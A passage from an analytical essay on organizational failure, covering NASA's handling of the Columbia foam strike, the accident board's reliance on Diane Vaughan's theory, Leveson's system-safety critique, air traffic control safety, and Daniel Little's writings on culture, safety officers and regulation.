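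Senior officials denied undue schedule pressure, but employees reported it and the Board believed them. The Board was less certain about its effect, finding that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions. One worker thought the pressure must act subconsciously, saying "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does." This closely resembles Vaughan's idea that production pressure works before people weigh their options. But it is an employee's guess about other people's minds, and the monthly briefings on days of remaining margin are better evidence that the pressure existed than that it changed any decision.

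### The requests for pictures

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later foam from the ramp hit its left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day. None of their cameras had a clear view of the impact, partly because one was out of focus, so the head of their group asked a shuttle manager to get pictures of the wing from the Defense Department. An official of United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, made a second request by telephone on 21 January. That afternoon Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, made a third by e-mail, asking whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

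The team wanted pictures because its calculations could not establish how much damage the foam had done. Its formula for tile damage, Crater, estimates how deeply an object will penetrate a tile from the object's size, density and speed and the tile's strength and density. Engineers had tested Crater on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece was about 1,200. The formula predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted the result because Crater had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer. A similar formula for the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's leading edge predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. The team judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than the ice used to test the formula. Both adjustments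 lowered the estimated damage, and nobody had tested either on so large a piece.

Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which made decisions during the flight. On 22 January she learned that two managers had approached the Defense Department about getting pictures of the shuttle without her permission. She asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers assessing the damage. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board obtained, Ham said that even if the pictures showed something, "we couldn't do anything about it".

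The engineers mistakenly took this as a final answer to their own request. A contractor's manager had told Rocha's co-chair that only a "mandatory need" would justify pictures, and most of the team could not tell investigators what that meant. The engineers needed pictures to find out whether the damage was serious, but to get them they had to show that it was. The Board concluded that managers had made engineers prove the shuttle was unsafe, much as Lund said NASA had done to Thiokol in 1986. Rocha wrote an e-mail saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

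On 24 January the team reported that its analysis showed no threat to the flight, but stressed how uncertain that analysis was. A manager summarized this orally for Ham's team, without the charts. Ham asked whether it would be "a turnaround issue only", and he agreed. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

It is unclear how much danger the managers saw. About an hour after the cancellation, Ham asked by e-mail whether foam was too light to do dangerous damage. Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration, replied that afternoon with a capitalized "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, whom the managers trusted, was an expert on the tiles but not on the carbon panels. He wrote that a large enough piece could destroy the vehicle and its crew, but that he expected only a gouge across two or three tiles. The Board writes that the key managers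 were "admitting the danger", and later that they did not believe, at a fundamental level, that foam posed a critical threat. Both statements could be true if the managers accepted the danger in principle and relied on Schomburg's assessment of this particular strike.

At the Board's request, NASA later studied whether anyone could have saved the crew. It rated a repair in orbit as high-risk, but thought a rescue by Atlantis conceivable. Technicians could have had Atlantis ready by 10 February, and Columbia's crew could have kept the air breathable until the 15th. The rescue scenario assumed that managers asked for pictures by the third day of the flight, sent astronauts out to inspect the wing on the fifth, and knew the damage was catastrophic before the seventh. Ham stopped the requests for pictures on the seventh day, so the best chance of a rescue may already have gone. That does not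 justify her reason for stopping them, since nobody had checked whether a rescue was possible.

### Why the reforms did not hold

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident" as the foam. It defined culture as the values, norms, beliefs and practices that govern how an institution works. It traced the accident to the compromises made to get the shuttle approved, years of tight budgets and schedule pressure, and the treatment of an experimental vehicle as an operational one. NASA had come to rely on past success instead of testing, organizational barriers kept safety information from reaching those who needed it, and managers made decisions through an informal chain of command.

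The Board found that three conditions from 1986 had returned by 2003: too little concern about departures from expected performance, a silent safety programme, and schedule pressure. But the two decisions were made differently. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger, and their executives overruled them within hours. Columbia's engineers had days to study the damage, never recommended an emergency measure, and eventually agreed that the shuttle could land safely.

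In December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, debris struck Atlantis, and the next day Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm in 2003, but managers also declined the other ways of checking for damage. The Board took the contrast as a sign of poor institutional memory. The contrast also suggests that NASA became more cautious after Challenger and then relaxed, rather than that its culture never changed.

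Part of the explanation is that NASA never fully carried out the reforms. The Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA created a headquarters office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority, and the safety staff at its centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organization. The shuttle programme then lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade. A 1996 contract passed much of the responsibility for safety to United Space Alliance, and NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed an independent safety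 body that could stop any launch by withholding its approval. It is therefore difficult to tell whether the reforms failed because of NASA's culture or because they lacked money and authority.

### How independent is the Board's support for Vaughan?

The Board named Vaughan's theory in its history of the foam and applied it to NASA's decisions. Its agreement does not strongly confirm the theory, because the Board did not reach this view independently of her. Vaughan's CV lists her as a consultant to the investigation, a research analyst, a member of the writing staff and the "author" of chapter 8, which draws the argument together and compares Columbia with Challenger. In *NASA Revisited*, her article on the case for the American Journal of Sociology, she writes that the Board, like the Rogers Commission, discovered an organizational failure behind the technical one, but some of what it discovered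 came from her.

Chapter 8 is therefore best read as Vaughan's application of her theory, which the Board endorsed. The endorsement is some evidence for the theory, since the Board also consulted other schools of thought and could have rejected her account. NASA's documents are stronger evidence because Vaughan did not write the e-mails about the foam or the labels under which NASA closed each case. Even a reader who dislikes her theory can see from them that NASA came to treat a prohibited event as routine maintenance.

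The best independent evidence comes from a review done before the accident, so hindsight about Columbia's loss cannot explain its conclusions. In 1999, after several close calls, NASA had a team examine the shuttle programme. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's summary, the team concluded that the programme was wrongly using previous success to justify greater risk, and that the desire to cut costs was eroding its ability to manage risk.

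### The system-safety reading

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, emphasises missing controls more than shared beliefs. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld argue that NASA built a strong system-safety programme after the Apollo fire of 1967 and then let it decay. The programme kept its name, but most of its important functions disappeared or passed to contractors.

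Little explains Leveson's general model approvingly in Understanding Society's *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016). Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, maintained by constraints on behaviour and by feedback that shows whether the constraints are holding. An accident happens when the controls at some level fail to enforce those constraints. The foam history fits this model well. The constraint was that the tank must not shed debris. NASA had no procedure for revising a hazard analysis when flights produced anomalies, so repeated violations did not force anyone to reconsider the danger. In October 2002 the tank's managers declared it safe to fly, but the danger was the damage its foam could do to the orbiter.

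Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also criticize the two schools the Board borrowed from. Normal accident theory holds that complex, high-risk technologies will inevitably fail at times, while high-reliability theory holds that good design and management can prevent catastrophe. The paper argues that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The Board had conceded that neither theory entirely suited Columbia, but it still judged NASA by traits taken from both.

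Leveson's approach is more useful for deciding what to repair, because an engineer can check whether someone has updated a hazard analysis. "Culture" is harder to check. The political scientist Todd La Porte calls it a "slippery concept" in *NASA Cultures*, a section of a history volume published by NASA, though he and the other authors still find it useful. If investigators infer a culture from bad decisions and then use it to explain those decisions, they have explained little. The Board partly avoids this circular reasoning, because engineers told it they had kept quiet for fear of ridicule. Vaughan's account is still needed to explain why capable people tolerated the missing controls for so long.

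### Little and Columbia

Little's 2023 post on technology failure names Columbia only in a list of cases for executives to study, and does not discuss the accident or the Board's conclusions. His post on Leveson and *The power of case studies in system safety* (Understanding Society, 2020) do not mention the accident. In the 2020 post, he recommends Vaughan and Leveson and proposes a week of training for senior managers, built on case studies and simulations. In 2003, the Board had similarly recommended exercises in which the Mission Management Team would face emergencies with many unknowns.

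*Empowering the safety officer?* (Understanding Society, 2018) does not mention Columbia either, but the accident bears more directly on Little's argument there that a safety officer outside the normal chain of command would probably have stopped the Challenger launch. By 2002 NASA had a head of safety at headquarters, Bryan O'Connor. At the October review he questioned the case for flying with the foam problem, and the participants changed its label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", but the flight went ahead. In January he left the question of pictures to the shuttle's managers. O'Connor's office lacked the real power that Little wants a safety officer to have, but that power would not have been enough, because an officer who believes a problem is understood has no reason to intervene. When a safety manager from headquarters called a safety official at the Johnson Space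 Center about the pictures, the official said he had heard that the strike was "in-family", NASA's term for a familiar and understood problem.

Little has not applied his argument about culpable executives to Columbia, and it only partly fits. He blames Challenger's managers because they put business ahead of specific, well-founded warnings from engineers. Ham had no recommendation to overrule, and by 24 January she had been told that the engineers saw no threat to the flight. She also had little to gain by refusing the pictures. Taking them would have interrupted some experiments, but losing Columbia would wreck the schedule she was trying to protect. Her failure to ask who wanted the pictures, and why, looks like negligence rather than a choice of schedule over lives.

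The argument is stronger for the decision to keep flying in October 2002. Dittemore and Ham both attended the review and did not challenge the reasoning. Three months later, with Columbia in orbit, Ham wrote to Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Her e-mail does not show when she formed that opinion, but if she already held it in October, she let a flight proceed for reasons she knew were poor, when stopping it would have endangered the Node 2 date. Headquarters bears a different responsibility, for keeping to that date after the schedule had no slack left, but the Board cites no evidence that NASA's administrator knew of the foam and put the schedule first.

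## Air traffic control and Little's general account of why technical organizations fail

The Challenger and Columbia disasters alone cannot show which features of an organization cause disasters, because safe organizations might have the same features. Vaughan supplied a comparison in her next major study, *Dead Reckoning* (2021), on American air traffic control. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2023), she presents air traffic control as her "negative case", a system that "gets it (mostly) right". According to OOW Section's *Announcement* (2022), she combined archival research with fieldwork in four Boston-area facilities and followed the system from its origins to 2017.

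### How controllers keep aircraft apart

Little discussed the book in *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (Understanding Society, 2023). He takes its central finding to be that safety depends mainly on the people in the towers and control centres. Controllers know the official procedures, but they also share trained habits of seeing, judging and acting that they could not fully write down. Vaughan calls this shared knowledge "ethno-cognition". Little compares it to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, in which a beginner in radiology gradually learns to read an X-ray. Little thinks Vaughan similarly learned to see the sky as a trained controller does.

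The system around the controllers grew piecemeal. Federal budget limits delayed long-range radar. The spread of jets and the military's need for staff during the Vietnam War affected air traffic control in ways nobody had foreseen. The people running the system mostly fitted new equipment and practices into what they already had, and Vaughan found that the few attempts to redesign everything at once failed. Controllers and their facilities made the additions work with what she calls "tools of repair", improvised adjustments to local conditions. They also improvised on a very large scale on 11 September 2001. According to Columbia News' *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers*, more than 650 facilities together grounded 4,000 flights in two hours, though they had never had to do anything like it before.

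But improvised repairs can also be dangerous. The stronger leak test that damaged the putty in the shuttle's boosters was a local adjustment too. One likely difference is that controllers learn of their mistakes sooner. A controller who lets two aircraft converge can usually see it on a screen and turn one of them away. Nobody could correct a booster joint after ignition, and engineers could learn little from a safe return about whether the last repair had helped. If this difference explains the controllers' success, their way of working will not transfer easily to rockets or refineries. Controllers also don't deserve all the credit for the safety record, since airliners carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby traffic.

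### Staffing and automation

Vaughan warns against treating controllers as a cost to cut, and Little endorses the warning in Understanding Society. Airlines and governments keep looking for savings, and new technology seems to let towers run with fewer people. Little argues that each cut makes a collision slightly more likely. Because collisions are so rare, a tower could be short of staff for years without visible harm, which would make the saving look sensible. Little does not say how many controllers are enough, so his argument supports caution about cuts but cannot show whether a particular staffing level is safe.

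Automation has already taken away some of controllers' skills and many of their jobs, according to a reviewer quoted by the University of Chicago Press. A 2019 Understanding Society post on electronic health records quotes Nancy Leveson's book *Safeware* (1995) on the effects of automation. Leveson argues that automation moves people into maintenance, repair and supervision rather than removing them from a system, and that their mistakes in these roles can be extremely serious. She adds that automatic controls can hide a problem in its early stages because they keep correcting for it. A controller who mainly supervises a machine would therefore have less practice and perhaps less warning when the machine failed. This is a good reason not to assume that technology can simply replace experienced staff, though it doesn't show that any given tool makes flying more dangerous.

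Two collisions are relevant to the staffing claim. When two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one controller was working two stations while a colleague rested. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. One controller was covering two positions, handling both helicopters and airliners.

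Another cause of the Washington collision was a helicopter route that ran close to the approach to one of the runways, a problem that another controller would not have removed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, counted 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport were less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. In January 2026 the board faulted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, for where it placed the route and for failing to act on the data it had.

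This looks much like the history of the foam strikes, with a dangerous event recurring and ending safely each time. The counts make it hard to treat air traffic control as a purely safe case, but they do not prove normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. Many of these encounters were probably legal, because controllers may let pilots keep apart by sight, and the counts do not show that officials examined the risk and accepted it, as the theory requires.

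### Four sources of failure

In a 2023 post on technology failure on his blog, Understanding Society, Little sorts the causes of disasters into system failures, organizational dysfunctions, behavioral shortcomings and regulatory shortcomings. He treats these categories as overlapping because most or all of them often contribute to the same accident.

Little's example of a system failure is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. An instrument on a tower of flammable liquid could measure the level only up to ten feet, the highest level the rules allowed. Above that, the operators had only an alarm, which they routinely ignored. They could not tell that the liquid had risen to 80 feet and then to the top, where it overflowed. He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who calls a system "tightly coupled" when a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone has time to work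 out what is wrong.

Little gives Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, as an example of organizational dysfunction. He includes cost-cutting, poor communication between units and a weak safety culture in this category. He observes that executives often say safety is their first priority but measure it by working days lost to injury, which does not measure the risk of an explosion.

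Little uses "behavioral shortcomings" to mean lapses by individuals, such as when a distracted supervisor fails to brief the next shift or a maintenance crew departs from its training to finish on time. His examples include the toxic gas release at Bhopal, India.

Little explains regulatory shortcomings most fully through the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice because of an automated flight-control system called MCAS. The FAA had delegated much of the checking of the aircraft to Boeing's own experts. *Regulatory delegation at the FAA*, published on Understanding Society in October 2019, draws on New York Times reporting that the agency never fully analysed MCAS. Boeing made the system more aggressive late in the design and did not submit a safety assessment of the change. Boeing and its allies had also lobbied for a 2018 law that delegated even more. Under that law, the FAA must conduct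 an investigation or inspection to justify taking back control of a certification before it can do so. A former lawyer at the agency told the newspaper that the act "mandated regulatory capture", meaning it put the regulator at the service of the industry.

Little's list names production pressure among the organizational dysfunctions, as a reason top managers resist shutting a process down while someone sorts out an anomaly. It does not name normalization of deviance, but it includes parts of the idea under separate headings. Little puts the ignored alarm at Texas City under system failures, and inspectors who yield to pressure to overlook "minor" deviations under behavioral shortcomings. His list explains why managers might ignore a warning, but because it separates these examples, it does not explain how people with no such motive stop seeing it as a warning. That was the problem Vaughan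 set out to solve.

The list is also in tension with *Dead Reckoning* on one point. Little quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, an expert on industrial accidents, on old refineries that have been added to for longer than anyone can remember. Little infers that nobody there fully understands the whole plant, and he considers this a source of failure. Yet air traffic control grew similarly, and he praises Vaughan for showing how people inside it kept it working. Piecemeal growth is probably dangerous mainly where the people who run the system seldom see how its parts behave together. Controllers work with their patched system all day, while refinery operators may encounter a particular combination of faults only once.

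### From actors to organizations

Little's general theory has changed since he wrote about Challenger in 2019. In his book *A New Social Ontology of Government* (2020), he explained failures in agencies and companies by looking at the people inside them and how they deal with one another. Understanding Society's *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries* (2022) lists the book's main causes of failure as poor communication, conflicting priorities, corruption, capture by powerful outsiders and principal-agent problems. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acting for a superior has different interests and knows more about the work.

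Stalin's economic ministries are an extreme case. Factory managers knew far more about production than the officials above them, and orders from the top were often vague. When those officials threatened to punish missed targets, managers made private deals with one another and hid their true output. Little, discussing Paul Gregory and Andrei Markevich's research in Soviet archives, sees many similarities between the ministries and both the US Environmental Protection Agency and General Motors. The case suggests a danger in relying on punishment after an accident, since people who expect to be punished have a reason to hide the next problem.

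This approach suits his explanation of Challenger, which rested on executives' interests and priorities. But before 2023 he was already considering failures that nobody's interests explain. In a January 2022 post on the French collapse of 1940, he follows the historian Marc Bloch, a staff officer in that campaign, who thought that French commanders were "incapable of thinking in terms of a new war". They worked at a slower tempo than the Germans, and line and staff officers understood too little of each other's situation. In this account, capable people fail because of assumptions they share, which is close to what Vaughan means by a culture of production.

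In Understanding Society's *Are organizations emergent?* (2023), Little says explicitly that he has moved away from a strictly actor-centred approach and now wants to ask about causes at the level of the organization itself, though he still thinks the book's observations are accurate. He imagines two chemical plants, Alpha and Beta, that make similar products in similar ways. Alpha has a history of fires, cost reductions and poor training, and its supervisors do not believe executives would want them to interrupt production over an odd temperature reading. Beta has well-funded training and maintenance, and its supervisors believe they would have support. Workers and managers come and go at both plants for decades, but newcomers learn their plant's habits, and Alpha keeps having more accidents although nobody there intends them.

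Little concludes that organizations have properties that are "emergent" in a modest sense. These properties persist when the individuals change, and they affect what individuals do. This is partly a return to an older view, since he had already treated organizations as structures in their own right in Understanding Society's *Do organizations have causal powers?* (2011).

The example makes the idea clear but is weak evidence for it, because Little invented the plants and gave them different owners, budgets, training and cultures all at once. If Alpha's owner kept its budget low for thirty years, that alone might explain the accidents. A reader who commented on the post raised a related objection, that an owner's priorities are not a property of the plant. If the owner is the cause, new managers at Alpha will face the same pressure as the old ones, much as NASA's managers worked under budgets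 and expectations set in Washington.

The post brings Little closer to Vaughan's view, though it does not mention Challenger. He now treats production pressure as one of the things that persist at Alpha while people come and go, and as a cause of accidents even when no one chooses profit over lives. He could hold this view and keep his verdict on the launch, because a person can be to blame for a bad decision that the organization made likely.

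The FAA is a hard case for claims about the character of a whole organization. It employs the controllers whom Vaughan and Little admire, but it also drew the helicopter route in Washington and left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing. Any lasting properties seem to belong to particular parts of the agency or to particular tasks.

### Changing minds or changing practices

In Understanding Society's *Organizational culture* (2019), Little draws on Edgar Schein, a leading writer on the subject, who defines an organization's culture as its basic assumptions about the correct way to "perceive, think, feel, and behave". Schein holds that leaders help to create this culture, and Little infers that they have a core responsibility to build one that favours safety. This gives him a further reason to hold executives responsible for disasters, because they would answer for their staff's habits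 as well as their own decisions.

The post offers only weak evidence for this conclusion. Little quotes an advisory committee on nuclear reactor safety, which discussed severe corrosion discovered late at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The committee thought a major accident might have been imminent and suspected a degraded safety culture, but it admitted that the available statistics could not measure whether a better safety culture is associated with safer performance. For the influence of leaders, Little cites two field studies in which ethical or charismatic leadership was associated with less rudeness at work. However, a leader who can make an office more civil may not be able to make engineers more suspicious of a familiar fault. Little himself had warned in Understanding Society's *Culture change within an organization* (2013) that the habits of a workforce can seriously interfere with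 how an organization is meant to run.

In *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (Understanding Society, 2018), Little describes Hopkins's doubt that companies should even try to change how people think. Hopkins considers this "nigh impossible", but thinks a company can set up structures to monitor whether people follow procedures, even ones they consider pointless. He says seat belt campaigns had little effect until drivers had to pay fines.

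Little thinks ordinary safety routines are not very effective against rare catastrophes, because the events that lead to one seldom occur in daily work. He therefore recommends that a company identify its worst possible accident, find the events that tend to precede it, and investigate every time one occurs. His model is air traffic control. In his example, the rules require two miles between aircraft, and any approach within a mile and a half leads to a full investigation. (Actual standards vary with the airspace.) A drilling company could likewise investigate every failure of the cement that seals a well and every "kick", an unexpected flow of fluid into the well from the surrounding rock.

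NASA's history poses a serious problem for Hopkins's proposal, because NASA recorded and reviewed both its eroded O-rings and its lost foam, and kept flying. Data on close encounters near Washington also existed before the collision. An organization can normalize warnings in the process of diligently monitoring them. Hopkins's method needs a limit that does not change when flights end safely. NASA's reviewers had no such limit for erosion, whereas air traffic controllers cannot reduce the required separation between aircraft to a mile after a week without incidents.

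### Safety officers, dissenting engineers and regulators

Schein and Hopkins differ mostly on where a safety officer's authority comes from. Schein thinks an officer will be effective if executives show by their own conduct that they want to hear bad news. Hopkins would rather change whom the officer reports to. He says that before Deepwater Horizon, BP's safety experts had little power and answered to commercial managers who tended to put production first. Afterwards, BP gave them a strong voice that reached the boardroom. The two views overlap here, since only BP's leaders could have made that change, but they made it by altering the company's structure rather than by asking people to feel differently about safety.

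Dissenting engineers would benefit from a culture like Beta's, in which stopping work to check an odd reading is normal. Thiokol's engineers lacked that support in 1986, but even with it, they would have had to argue from incomplete data that the launch was too dangerous. A firm temperature limit, set in advance, would have required the managers to justify an exception instead. Mulloy's repeated waivers of his own launch constraint suggest that such a limit would have helped only if someone without a schedule to meet controlled the exceptions.

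The nuclear committee wanted indicators that would reveal a declining safety culture before an accident, but a regulator can hardly enforce a standard that nobody knows how to measure. Hopkins favours the "safety case" system used in Britain and Norway, in which a company must give the regulator a convincing documented argument that it has identified its major hazards and can control them. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

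However, a safety case depends on the competence of the official who reviews it. Hopkins insists that regulators must be skilled and well funded enough to match the best minds in the industry, and he thinks American regulators generally are not. Without that expertise, a company could in effect approve its own safety case, repeating the kind of delegation that failed with the 737 MAX. Little calls the design of effective oversight the "much harder question". He writes that problems of expertise, funding and industry resistance would remain even if hostility to regulation disappeared, and he does not claim to have solved them.
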